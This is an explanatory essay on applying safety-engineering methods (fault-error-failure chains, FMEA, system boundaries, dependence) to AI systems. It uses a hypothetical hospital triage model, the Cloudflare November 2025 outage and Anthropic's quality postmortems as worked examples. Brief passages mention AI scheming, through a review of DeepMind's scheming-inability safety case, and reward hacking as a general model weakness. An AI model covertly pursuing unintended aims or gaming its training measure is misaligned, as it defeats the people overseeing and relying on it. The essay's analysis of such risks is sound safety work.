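# Analysing AI systems as units that can fail and as parts that other systems depend on

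## The two roles of an AI system

An AI system can itself fail, as when a language model misreads a document or a vision system misses a pedestrian. It is often also part of a larger system, and other software, organisations and members of the public rely on its output. Harm can start in either role. A model that passes every test its developer can devise may still cause harm in a service that uses it badly. If a model stops working for an afternoon, the outage may affect nobody or half a city, depending on who relies on the model.

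Safety engineering is the study of how technical systems cause harm and how to prevent it. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) traces the field to about 1950, when engineers faced the new risks of space flight and some military equipment. Engineers extended its methods to software in the 1980s and are now extending them to AI.

### A hospital's referral letters

A hypothetical hospital receives 1,000 referral letters a day from family doctors. Fifty are urgent because the patient needs to see a specialist within days, for instance because they may have cancer. The other 950 can wait some weeks. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

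A language model reads each letter and labels it urgent or routine. A supplier hosts this model, and the hospital's software sends it the letters over the internet and gets labels back. A second model, the checking model, then checks the label. If the two models agree, the label goes straight to a booking system, which gives the patient an early appointment or a place on the ordinary waiting list. If they disagree, a clerk reads the letter and decides the label. The clerk sees no other letters. When the service is down, incoming letters go to a queue and staff sort them by hand.

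If both models label an urgent letter as routine, the booking system acts before anyone at the hospital reads it. The booking system cannot detect the error, because a wrong label has the same form as a right one.

### Faults, errors and failures

The usual vocabulary for tracing a mistake comes from Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. They define a system's service as its behaviour as perceived by its users, which may be people or other systems. A failure is an event in which the service departs from correct service. An error is a wrong state inside the system that may lead to a failure. A fault is the judged or supposed cause of an error.

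That qualification helps with AI, because a trained model seldom has a faulty line of code. Suppose the labelling model learned from letters that nearly always put the alarming symptom near the top, and so gives later passages little weight. An investigator might call that the fault. It lies dormant for most letters, but becomes active when a letter has its crucial sentence on the second page, after a long and uneventful history. The model's internal computation then puts too little weight on the symptom, which is the error. The error affects nobody outside the system until the model returns the label "routine", which is the failure. Many errors never cause a failure, because a later step overwrites the wrong value or some redundancy in the design masks it.

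The chain then repeats one level up. When a component fails, Avižienis and colleagues count the failure as a fault in the system that contains the component, and as an external fault for any other system that receives its service. In the referral service, the wrong label is a fault that produces an error, an urgent letter filed as routine. If the checking model flags the label and the clerk corrects it, the service as a whole has not failed. If the checking model doesn't flag it, the patient gets an appointment weeks too late, and the cancer clinic's list for this week is missing a patient.

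| Level | Fault | Error | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling model | Poor grasp of symptoms late in a letter | Too little weight on the crucial sentence | "Routine" on an urgent letter |
| Referral service | The wrong label | Urgent letter filed as routine | Appointment weeks too late |
| Cancer clinic | A patient missing from the list | A weekly plan without that patient | Late treatment |

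Dividing a system into parts has to stop somewhere. Avižienis and colleagues stop at what they call an atomic component, whose inner structure nobody can make out or needs to consider. The hosted model is atomic for the hospital but a system with its own parts for the supplier.

The component that produces a bad result may not be to blame for it. The booking system produced the late appointment, but it did exactly what the label required. *SETA* (2026), a paper on AI systems that combine several models, cautions against blaming even the first component seen to fail, since an earlier component may have made a subtle error that its incomplete specification missed. The paper's method instead measures how often each component broke its own specification in the cases where the whole system failed. This comes close to finding the real cause only if the specifications are sound and nearly complete,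 which is hard to achieve for a language model that reads letters.

Documents use these words differently. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) follows an international standard in which an error can be a person's mistake and a fault is its manifestation in the software, so error comes before fault. Other documents still use the order from fault to error to failure, for example *A Failure Mode Taxonomy and Severity Model for Ethereum Smart Contracts* (2026), which covers programs that run on a blockchain.

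### Reliability and safety

*Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) defines reliability as the probability that something does what its specification requires, over time and under given conditions. It defines safety as the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses, and argues that engineers have long confused the two.

Leveson's best-known illustration is the Mars Polar Lander. As the spacecraft's legs unfolded during the descent, they gave off spurious signals, as such legs normally do. The onboard software followed its requirements and treated the signals as proof of landing, so it shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. The spacecraft crashed even though its legs and software had both worked reliably. A whole system can also be reliable but unsafe. For example, a chemical plant may make its product without interruption while releasing toxic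 material into the neighbourhood.

Conversely, an unreliable service can be safe. Suppose the referral service broke down every afternoon, but enough trained staff were available to read every waiting letter the same day. Patients would still be safe. Engineers call a design fail-safe when it fails into a harmless state like this. Safety and reliability can also conflict. If the hospital shuts the service down whenever the labels look doubtful, the service becomes safer but less reliable.

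A system can meet its specification and still cause harm. By the hospital's figures, a model that labelled every letter routine would be right 950 times in 1,000. It would satisfy a contract requiring 95 per cent correct labels but miss every urgent patient.

For Leveson, a component that meets its requirements has not failed, however bad the requirements are. Safety engineers use this narrow sense when they speak of accidents in which no part failed. Avižienis and colleagues measure failure against what the system is for, so they would say that a model that meets a bad requirement has failed, with the fault in the specification. They grant that such failures are open to dispute and that people may recognise one only by its consequences. The two accounts differ mostly in how they use the word "failure". On either account, somebody has to repair the requirement, because making the model meet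 it more faithfully would not help.

Khlaaf finds a related confusion in work on AI, where "safe" often means that a system does what people intend. Safety engineering is concerned with harm to others, which can arise from the intention itself. In Khlaaf's example, a self-driving car must move into the correct lane before a turn. The corresponding safety requirement is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, accelerate, slow down or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared.

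### Where the boundary falls

All of this assumes that the analyst has chosen a system boundary, the term Avižienis and colleagues use for the frontier between a system and whatever it interacts with. If the analyst draws the boundary around the labelling model, the model is the system and the hospital is its environment. The analysis can then cover how often the model mislabels letters, but not whether anybody catches the mistakes. If the boundary is around the whole referral service, the model becomes a part. The analysis then includes the checking model, the clerk and the manual queue, but it leaves out the inside of the labelling model because the hospital has no access to it.

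Published analyses sometimes do not specify where an AI system ends and its surroundings begin. Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence, to show that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to do severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the argument left open whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its long-term memory, tools and guardrails. The surroundings were just as unclear, because the "internal deployment" it covered could mean a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Gmail. Deployment across the whole company might require much stronger evidence than deployment to a few teams.

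The European Union's AI Act places separate duties on providers of models and providers of systems. The Act's recitals, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, say that a model is an essential component of a system but needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become one. The European Commission explains that an AI agent will typically count as a system under this test because it usually has some kind of interface. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 official and technical documents, and found that the two terms were often not clearly distinguished. They count five partly conflicting senses of "AI model" in a single 2024 memorandum from the OECD, whose definitions many regulators borrow.

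The line between a model and the application built around it can determine who is taken to court. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which the developers of an application called AlienChat were tried for producing obscene material. The court convicted them and did not fault the underlying model, because it found that the parts they had built around the model had led it to produce the material.

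Even when a system's boundary is well drawn, the analysis must also cover its surroundings. McDermid and colleagues consider the same humanoid robot in a care home and in a factory. Near frail residents who move unpredictably, the robot needs limits on the force it can apply. In the factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work. Surroundings also matter for language models, though they are harder to see. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that prompts, connected tools and users' working habits all shape what a model does, and that its supplier may update it in ways the system's owner cannot control.

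### Upstream, downstream and dependence

A party that supplies a component or service is upstream of the parties that build on it or use it, which are downstream. The integrator is the party that builds the component into a larger system. The European Commission's *Article 3* gives the AI Act's nearest term, "downstream provider". For the hospital, the company that hosts the labelling model is upstream. The integrator is whoever joined the two models, the clerk's screen and the booking system into one service, which may be a software firm or the hospital's own IT department. The clinics and the patients are downstream, though the patients may not know that the model exists.

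McDermid and colleagues use the terms "upstream" and "downstream" for two kinds of safety work. Upstream work examines what a model can do in general, such as help somebody make a weapon, while downstream work examines one use in one setting. They are wary of judging a component apart from its use, and give the example of an electric motor for cars. One design might have a motor at each wheel and another a single motor on the rear axle, and allowing for every arrangement was harder than analysing an actual car. A general-purpose language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

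The link between the parties is dependence, which Avižienis and colleagues define as the extent to which one system's dependability affects another's. It ranges from complete independence to the point where any failure of the supplier's system causes the user's to fail. They define trust as accepted dependence, even if the user accepts it without thinking. By their measure, the fewer means the hospital has of tolerating the supplier's failures, the more it trusts the supplier.

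The labelling model fails as a unit when it marks an urgent letter as routine. The supplier could find this weakness with a set of test letters, without knowing anything about the hospital.

No such test would reveal the following harm. After two years without problems, the hospital has moved the staff who used to sort letters to other work. Then the supplier's service goes down. The model gives no wrong labels, and everyone can see that it has stopped. All 1,000 letters go to the manual queue as planned, but hardly anyone is there to read them, so 50 urgent patients wait among 950 others in no particular order. In the service's first month, when the old staff were still sorting letters, the same outage would have meant only some overtime. It does more harm now because the hospital has come to depend on the model, even though the model has not got worse.

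### What each method is for

Safety engineers have several methods for examining a service like this, each suited to a different question. Failure mode and effects analysis starts from a component, such as the labelling model, and works out what happens to the service if that component's output is late, missing or wrong. A fault tree starts from one unwanted event, such as an urgent patient booked as routine, and traces the combinations of smaller events that could cause it. Common-cause analysis looks for a shared weakness that could make the labelling model and the checking model fail together. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) looks for danger in how the parts control and inform one another, even when every part meets its requirements. A dependency map shows who can no longer work properly when the supplier's service stops. An assurance case sets out the reasons to believe that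 the service is good enough for this hospital. Those reasons may rest on the model itself or, as Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) prefer in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, mainly on simpler guards around it.

Khlaaf regards the two oldest of these tools, failure mode analysis and fault trees, as unsuitable for AI. Engineers developed them for hardware, whose parts break at random and at measurable rates, whereas software fails because of its design. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) still use failure mode analysis, as one step in a longer process that begins with the setting in which the system will operate. Khlaaf, too, describes failure mode analysis as a tool for finding component defects within a wider framework that covers the whole system's behaviour. The objection therefore applies most strongly to analysts who examine only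 the components.

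## A real case: the Cloudflare outage of November 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors. A request for a web page first reaches one of Cloudflare's machines, which screens it for attacks and either answers it from a stored copy or passes it to the website's own servers. Krebs on Security's *The Cloudflare Outage May Be a Security Roadmap* (2025) repeats the company's estimate that roughly 20 per cent of websites use its services. On 18 November 2025, a large part of this network returned error pages for about three hours.

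The problem reached the network through Bot Management, a machine-learning module that failed as a unit and that much of the network depended on. It contains a model that estimates whether a request came from a person or an automated program (a bot). The model's inputs are individual traits of the request, called features, and a file lists which features to use. Cloudflare rebuilds this file every five minutes and sends it to its whole network, because the people who run bots change their methods quickly. The model outputs a bot score, and customers write their own rules for what to do with it.

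### From a database to an error page

Within a day, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, published a detailed account, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025). At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on the database that supplies the feature file. They wanted queries to run under individual accounts instead of a shared one, to improve security and reliability. The change also gave those accounts a view of a second database, which held the tables underlying the first. The query that listed the features retrieved a table's columns without specifying a database. It had always returned one set of columns, but after the change it also returned duplicates, which went into the file as extra features.

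The module could load at most 200 features because it reserved a fixed amount of memory in advance to run faster. It normally used about 60, so the limit looked generous. When the file exceeded 200 features, the module raised an error. Prince says the file doubled in size, which would give only about 120 features, and does not explain how the count passed 200.

The effect depended on which version of the proxy, the program that handles each request, a customer was using. Cloudflare was moving its customers from an older proxy to a newer one, and both received the same oversized file. The newer proxy had no code to handle an error at this point, so it crashed, and visitors saw an error page instead of the website. The older proxy kept forwarding requests but gave each one a bot score of zero.

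### Stopping, or carrying on with a wrong value

Cloudflare's bot scores run from 1, for a request that is almost certainly automated, to 99, for one that almost certainly comes from a person. A score of zero means the module did not evaluate the request, according to Cloudflare's *Bot scores* documentation. Because zero is below 1, a rule that looks for low scores will treat an unevaluated visitor as a bot.

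Many customers probably had such a rule. Cloudflare's page of suggested settings, *Challenge bad bots*, advises customers to block requests with a score below 30 unless they come from known good bots. On the older proxy, this rule would have blocked every human visitor. Prince confirms that customers who blocked bots would have seen many false positives, while those whose rules didn't use the score noticed nothing.

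Differently worded rules would have had the opposite effect. By April 2026 Cloudflare was also suggesting a pair of rules that block a score of exactly 1 and challenge scores from 2 to 29. Neither rule covers a score of 0, so every bot would get in. Cloudflare could not have known the effect of its default value without knowing each customer's rules.

A check fails closed if it blocks everything when it stops working, and fails open if it lets everything through. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) treats the choice between them as a trade-off between security and reliability. The older proxy's zero accidentally caused it to fail closed for some customers and open for others.

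The zeros were harder to notice than a crash. A website looked healthy to its owner while its visitors were being refused, and the owner might have learned of it only from complaints. Continuing to run still did less damage overall than crashing, by Prince's account, and engineers moved some of Cloudflare's own services back to the older proxy during the outage.

The referral service faces the same choice whenever a label fails to arrive. If the software stops, the letter waits in the manual queue, where staff can see it. If the software instead fills in "routine" by default, the patient goes on the ordinary waiting list and nobody knows that the model never read the letter. If the checking model is also down and has the same default, the two models will appear to agree. A better default is a value that no later step can mistake for a label, such as "not read", with a rule that sends those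 letters to the clerk.

### Who else lost service

Several of Cloudflare's other products sent their traffic through the same proxy. Workers KV, a data store, began returning errors. Access, which checks people's identity before they open their employer's applications, relied on both the proxy and Workers KV. Most people who tried to log in through Access failed, though those already logged in could continue working. Access failed closed, meaning that nobody whose login failed got into an application. Email Security lost a source of data on senders' reputations, so it kept delivering mail but detected spam less accurately.

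Turnstile, a test that tells people from bots, did not load. Cloudflare used it on the login page of its dashboard, where customers control their settings. Customers who were not already logged in and had no access token for their software therefore could not change their settings when they most needed to. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the improvement plan that followed in December, lists this among the company's circular dependencies.

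Starting at about 11:48, some customers bypassed Cloudflare by redirecting visitors to their own servers, according to *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025) by ThousandEyes, a network-monitoring service owned by Cisco. Doing so meant giving up Cloudflare's bot filtering and the copies of their content it stored near visitors. The social network X switched at about 13:40 and became reachable again, but the network delay from Tokyo rose from 1.2 to 112 milliseconds.

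The effects spread well beyond technology companies. Chapman (2025), in *Cloudflare outage impacts thousands, disrupts transit systems, ChatGPT, X and more*, reported problems for users of New Jersey's public transport system. Semafor's *Cloudflare outage takes down large parts of the internet* (2025) named the AI chatbots Claude and ChatGPT among the services affected, and ThousandEyes listed their developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, among the companies affected.

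OpenAI (2025) gives the most exact record for ChatGPT. Between about 11:30 and 14:40 UTC, some people who opened ChatGPT in a browser got errors. The mobile apps, the interface for other companies' software and the systems behind them all kept working. OpenAI blames a faulty configuration at an outside network provider, which it does not name, but the times match Cloudflare's outage. The language model worked throughout, but whether people could use it depended on how they connected to it.

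### Two hours on a false trail

An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, and engineers started investigating a minute later. They were confused because the network kept recovering and then failing again. Cloudflare was updating its database cluster gradually, and the query produced a bad file only if it ran on an updated part, so every five minutes the network might receive a good file or a bad one. ThousandEyes found from outside that the same test of a website might succeed at 11:35, fail at 11:40 and succeed again at 11:45.

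Internal errors seldom behave like this, so the engineers suspected an attack. The suspicion was reasonable, since there had recently been a series of very large attacks from a network of hijacked devices called Aisuru. Then, by coincidence, Cloudflare's status page also went down. The page runs entirely on other companies' infrastructure, so some of the team thought an attacker was targeting it as well as Cloudflare's own systems.

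The team also began by trying to fix a symptom, the errors in Workers KV. At about 13:05 they got Workers KV and Access to bypass the failing proxy, which reduced the damage. By 13:37 they were confident that the feature file was the trigger. They stopped production of new files at 14:24, and at 14:30 they had an earlier, good file in place across the network. Most traffic then recovered. A backlog of login attempts overwhelmed the dashboard until about 15:30, and at 16:04 Cloudflare (2025) was still warning customers on its status page that bot scores would be intermittently wrong. Everything was working normally by 17:06.

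Customers saw the first errors at 11:28, so the diagnosis took a little over two hours and the main repair less than one. Entropic Thoughts' *Questions for Cloudflare* argues from this that the engineers had enough control, since they could have copied an older file into place at any time, but did not know that they needed to. Gergely estimates in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that a logged error message and an alert at the point of failure would have saved an hour or two.

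### Fault, error and failure, step by step

The chain from fault to error to failure runs through the outage as it did through the referral service.

| Part | Fault | Error | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-file generator | Query that specifies no database | Duplicate features in the list | Oversized file sent to the network |
| Newer proxy | Oversized file, and no code to handle the error | Crashed program | Error page instead of the website |
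| Older proxy | Oversized file | No computed score | Zero passed on as the score |
| Customer's website behind the older proxy | Score of zero | Human visitor classed as a bot | Visitor turned away |
| Cloudflare dashboard | Missing Turnstile test | Incomplete login | Customer locked out |

The first row involves a judgement about what to blame. The defect in the query was dormant until the permissions change activated it. One could equally blame the change itself, although it did what the engineers intended and the database's answers were accurate. One could also blame the module's fixed limit or the newer proxy's missing error handling. In May 2026 Cloudflare identified code that assumed its input would always be valid as a weakness shared by this outage and another in December. That choice is useful because the same weakness would have let in other bad files.

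The model does not appear in the table. If Cloudflare had tested the model's accuracy that morning on a million requests of known origin, the testers would have loaded a valid feature file, and the model would have done as well as it had the day before. A perfectly accurate model would have failed in the same way. To find the weakness, somebody had to give each proxy a file with 201 features and check what a visitor to a website then received. Even that test would not have revealed which customers blocked requests scoring below 30, or that the dashboard's login depended on Turnstile.

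### Which links the remedies cut

Prince's account ends with four remedies. The first is to check configuration files that Cloudflare generates itself as strictly as files from users. This would stop the module from using the oversized file before either proxy could go wrong. It is the best of the four for this outage, provided that the module keeps using its last good file after rejecting a new one. It would not stop a file of the right size and form whose features were useless.

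The second is to add more global kill switches, which let engineers turn off a faulty feature everywhere at once. A switch for Bot Management would disconnect the module from the proxy, but only after the damage had started and someone had worked out what to turn off. The engineers were not confident of the trigger until 13:37, so using a switch then would have saved at most 53 minutes of the main outage. The switch would also need to supply a sensible default score, or customers would again get scores of zero.

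A kill switch can also cause an outage. On 5 December, engineers used one to disable some test rules of a type they had never used it on before, as Cloudflare (2025) reported the same day. The older proxy looked for a result that the disabled rule had not produced, and for about 25 minutes it returned errors to customers who accounted for 28 per cent of Cloudflare's web traffic. The newer proxy was unaffected this time. Surfing Complexity still supports kill switches, but points out that every feature added for reliability also adds complexity, which creates new ways to fail.

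The third remedy is to stop error reports from using up the machines' resources. During the outage, Cloudflare's debugging tools used so much processing power that they slowed responses. Fixing this removes that side effect but would not have prevented any error pages.

The fourth is a review of how every module in the proxy behaves when something goes wrong. If the review leads to changes, a failed module will no longer bring down the proxy, whether the cause is a bad file or something else. Under the December plan, for example, when Bot Management fails, the proxy should let requests through with a passable classification instead of dropping them. Some bots will then get in, which most shops would accept for an hour but a website under attack might not.

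None of the four slows the spread of a bad file or frees the dashboard's login from Turnstile. The December plan addresses both problems by requiring Cloudflare to release configuration changes in stages, as it already did with new software, and to remove circular dependencies or provide ways around them. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) announced on 1 May that the work was complete. Cloudflare expects that its monitoring would now catch the same faulty file after it had affected only a small percentage of traffic. That is plausible for the newer proxy, whose crashes immediately cause a jump in error pages. The older proxy's scores of zero produced no such jump, so the monitoring would have to track the scores themselves to catch the problem in time.

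## How an AI component fails

When Cloudflare's two proxies received the same oversized file, the newer one crashed and the older one kept running with a meaningless score. Engineers try to predict such differences with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which McDermid and colleagues describe as working up from a component's failures to their effects on the system.

### The labelling model, row by row

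An FMEA begins with the component's functions. The labelling model has one function. For every referral letter it receives, it must return the word "urgent" or the word "routine", correctly and within a minute. This precision is useful because the model can fail each part of the requirement separately.

The analyst then lists the failure modes. People tend to think of failures they have already seen, so many analysts prompt themselves with guide words from the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method developed in the chemical industry. McDermid and colleagues list four: "omission", "commission", "too much" and "other than". Applied to labels, "omission" means that none arrives. "Commission" means that the model labels something it should have left alone, such as a doctor's thank-you note, and the booking system makes an unrequested appointment. "Too much" might mean so many urgent labels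 that the early appointments run out. "Other than" covers both a wrong label and a reply that is not a label at all. None of the four fits a late reply well, so versions of HAZOP for software often add "early" and "late".

For each failure mode, the analyst notes the local effect where the component connects to its neighbours and the effect on the whole service. The analyst then rates the severity of the effect, the likelihood of the failure and its detectability, commonly from 1 to 10. Confusingly, a high detectability rating means the failure is hard to detect. Many analysts multiply the three ratings to rank the failure modes.

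The rows below apply if the hospital's software waits one minute for a label, rejects any reply except the two permitted words, and puts letters without a label in the manual queue. The ratings are invented.

| Failure mode | Local effect | Effect on the service | Severity | Likelihood | Detectability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reply | Software stops waiting | Letter waits in the manual queue | 4 | 5 | 1 | 20 |
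| Late reply | Label arrives after the letter has joined the queue | Two bookings for one patient | 3 | 5 | 4 | 60 |
| Unreadable reply | Software rejects the reply | Letter waits in the manual queue | 4 | 3 | 2 | 24 |
| Wrong label that looks right | Software accepts "routine" for an urgent letter | Appointment weeks too late, if the checking model agrees | 9 | 4 | 7 | 252 |

The products are a rough guide at best. The ratings are ranks, so a severity of 8 isn't twice as bad as a severity of 4, and multiplying ranks can hide how severe a failure is. A possibly fatal failure rated 9, 2 and 2 scores 36, the same as a nuisance rated 3, 4 and 3, so it is safer to look at severity first.

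The rows are more useful for the changes they suggest, which McDermid and colleagues call derived safety requirements. These are extra functions or checks that the design needs because of a known failure mode. For example, the software should discard any label that arrives after the minute is up, which removes the double bookings. The unreadable reply is harmless only because the software rejects it. If the software instead treated everything except the exact word "urgent" as routine, a reply of "urgent, possible cancer" would put the patient on the ordinary waiting list, and the severity would rise from 4 to 9.

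Missing and unreadable replies both occur in real services. On 16 June 2026, about 10 per cent of requests to Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models began to return errors at 17:23 UTC, and the company posted a public notice at 17:29, according to its *Elevated errors across many models* (2026). In August, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra returned incomplete or malformed answers to some customers for about ten and a half hours, according to the outage tracker IsDown's *Unexpected GPT-5.6 Terra responses* (2026). The hospital could detect either problem without the supplier's help by counting errors and rejected replies and raising an alarm when the count jumps, but a wrong label would not show up in either count.

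### Why a model does not fail like a valve

FMEA's likelihood column reflects its origins in hardware. An engineer can look up how often valves of the same type have stuck, and a new valve will probably work where a worn one failed. A model does not wear out. Its weaknesses are present from the day it is trained, and every copy has them, so replacing one copy with another does not remove them. Its failures look random mostly because nobody knows which input it will receive next.

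In *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, Burton (2022) adapts the fault-error-failure chain to machine learning. Limits in the training data or the model's design leave the trained model with what Burton calls an insufficiency. Certain inputs, called triggering conditions, expose the insufficiency and produce a wrong output. The system then acts unsafely unless a later step, such as a plausibility check or a redundant calculation, catches the output. In the referral service, the insufficiency is the labelling model's poor recognition of symptoms mentioned late in a letter, and the triggering condition is a letter with its crucial sentence on the second page.

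Burton proposes an analysis similar to FMEA that treats each insufficiency as a failure mode. The analyst asks how well work before release removes the insufficiency's causes, how well checks during operation stop the remaining errors, and what could weaken either, such as too little of some kind of training data. The hospital's table lists wrong outputs rather than insufficiencies, because the hospital cannot look inside the model. The supplier can investigate the insufficiencies, but it has never seen the hospital's letters, so it cannot tell which insufficiencies matter at the hospital.

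McDermid and colleagues suggest a way to join the two. Researchers have described several general weaknesses of AI models. One is distributional shift, in which the inputs in use differ from those in training. Another is reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well on its training measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. McDermid and colleagues compare these weaknesses to the physics of failure, the general processes that cause particular breakdowns. They would treat each weakness as a class of deviations and ask what it would look like in a specific setting.

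Their example is a self-driving car that moves from France to Germany. "Distributional shift" is too vague to test, but an engineer can check whether the two countries have different road signs, and whether the signs they share have the same meaning and the same size, so that the car detects them from the same distance. McDermid and colleagues call the idea speculative. It is fairly easy to say what a conventional system deviates from because its job is narrow, but harder for a general-purpose model.

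The hospital is better placed because it has given the model a narrow job. Its list might include a group of family doctors whose new software prints the reason for referral at the end of the letter, or a new children's clinic whose patients have illnesses that were rare in the training data. Staff can test the model on each entry. For the new letter format, they could take 50 urgent letters that the model labels correctly, move the crucial sentence to the last paragraph, and count how many labels change. The method still depends on someone thinking of the new format before it arrives.

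### Answers that get worse unnoticed

Burton's analysis leaves out faults in the software and hardware that run a model, because existing safety standards deal with them. But these faults can also produce wrong answers that look right. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes three bugs that made its Claude models give worse answers even though the models themselves hadn't changed. In April 2026 the company published a similar account, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, about three changes to its programming tool Claude Code and related products.

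| Cause | Effect on answers | Introduced | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Lower quality | 5 August 2025 | 4 September |
| Faulty server setting | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, errors in code | 25 August 2025 | 2 September |
| Compiler bug | Most probable next word sometimes dropped | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 to 12 September |
| Lower default reasoning effort | Less intelligent answers | 4 March 2026 | 7 April |
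| Earlier reasoning deleted at every turn | Forgetfulness and repetition | 26 March 2026 | 10 April |
| Instruction to write less | Worse code | 16 April 2026 | 20 April |

The routing bug is the only one of the six for which Anthropic gave the share of requests affected. It initially sent 0.8 per cent of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company distributed traffic made the problem worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 per cent of requests were misrouted. Users whose requests had reached a wrong server were likely to have their next ones sent there too, so the bad answers were spread unevenly among users. About 30 per cent of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted.

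Users complained from early August, but Anthropic did not open an investigation until late in the month, about three weeks after the routing bug began. By comparison, the June 2026 errors reached the status page in six minutes. The company's evaluations missed the August decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. The three bugs also overlapped and produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints did not point to a single cause.

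The compiler bug was especially hard to pin down. The software chose each next word using a fast approximate method for finding the most probable candidates, and under some conditions this method returned completely wrong results. A workaround that engineers had added in December 2024 for a related problem hid the bug until August, when they removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. After that, the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the outcome.

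The changes of 2026 also got past the tests. The bug that deleted Claude's earlier reasoning passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm its cause. It affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. Weeks of testing showed no sign of harm from the instruction to write less, but when engineers later ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a drop of 3 per cent. Anthropic had deliberately lowered the reasoning effort to make answers faster, and later judged this to be a mistake. Unlike the bugs of 2025, the three changes did not reach customers who sent requests straight to the model through Anthropic's programming interface, as the hospital does with its own supplier.

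There is weaker evidence of a similar problem at OpenAI. In August 2026, a subscriber wrote in *Why is GPT-5.6 failing long-context tasks?*, a thread on the company's user forum, that OpenAI had acknowledged mistakenly moving about 3 per cent of some paid requests to a smaller model. In another thread, *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* (2026), someone who appears to work for OpenAI wrote instead that the company may limit access to some models because of activity on a customer's account. A customer could hardly tell whether a downgrade was a mistake or company policy. One user in the second thread reported that the screen still showed the larger model's name.

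The hospital would struggle to notice such a decline by itself. Suppose the labelling model normally misses 2 per cent of urgent letters, or one patient a day, and a fault at the supplier doubles the rate. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the hospital would need to check the model's labels on roughly 400 urgent letters. A clerk who re-read 100 random letters a day would find about five urgent ones, so the check would take 80 days, which is 50 days longer than Anthropic's routing bug lasted.

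A faster way is to keep 400 old letters that doctors agree were urgent and send them through the live service every night. Anthropic similarly decided, after the 2025 bugs, to run its quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers. The nightly test works well for a fault that affects every request, but a fault that affects 0.8 per cent of requests would affect only about three of the 400 letters on a given night, and the hospital would probably see nothing unusual.

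### What a clean test record supports

The likelihood column of an FMEA should be based on a measured rate where one is available. Suppose the hospital tests the model on n urgent letters and it misses none. If the letters are independent and the true miss rate is p, the chance of missing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95 per cent upper bound, the highest miss rate still reasonably compatible with the result. For small p, this bound is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

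With no misses among 150 urgent letters, the upper bound on the miss rate is 2 per cent. The hospital receives that many urgent letters in three days, though somebody would have to read 3,000 letters to find them. Three days without a miss therefore do not rule out a miss rate of 2 per cent, which would mean missing one urgent patient a day. A single miss among the 150 would raise the bound to about 3 per cent.

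McDermid and colleagues note that targets in conventional safety engineering can be one unsafe failure in a million operations, or fewer. To support that figure by testing alone, the system would have to process about three million urgent letters without missing one, and the hospital would need 164 years to receive that many.

The calculation also assumes that the test letters are a fair sample of the letters the model will meet. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) define a classifier's reliability in terms of the probability that it misclassifies an input drawn at random according to the operational profile, a description of how people will use the system. The same model therefore has a different reliability under a different profile.

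Suppose the labelling model misses 1 per cent of urgent letters when the crucial symptom is near the top and 20 per cent when it comes late. At the first hospital, one urgent letter in 20 mentions the symptom late, so the miss rate is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20, or just under 2 per cent. A second hospital receives longer letters, and half of its urgent ones mention the symptom late. Its miss rate is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 20, or 10.5 per cent. If it also gets 50 urgent letters a day, it misses about five of them a day, compared with about one at the first hospital. Test results from the first hospital, though accurate there, would greatly understate the miss rate at the second.

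Burton puts the same dependence into a formal condition. A supplier states assumptions A about the inputs, for example that letters are typed and in English, and a guarantee G about the outputs. Ideally G would hold for every input that satisfies A. Nobody can show this for a realistic model, so Burton replaces it with a probability:

P(G holds | A holds) ≥ AC

AC is the lowest acceptable probability, and each input counts in proportion to how often it occurs in use. Nobody knows those proportions exactly for a setting as complex as road traffic, so Burton concludes that any measured failure rate only approximates the real one.

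A test set full of long, awkward letters is good at exposing weaknesses, but its miss rate will be far higher than the rate in daily use. A random sample gives a fair estimate of the daily rate but may contain hardly any awkward letters. Dong and colleagues treat finding faults and assessing reliability as two different kinds of testing. The hospital needs both and should not quote a failure rate from the fault-finding tests.

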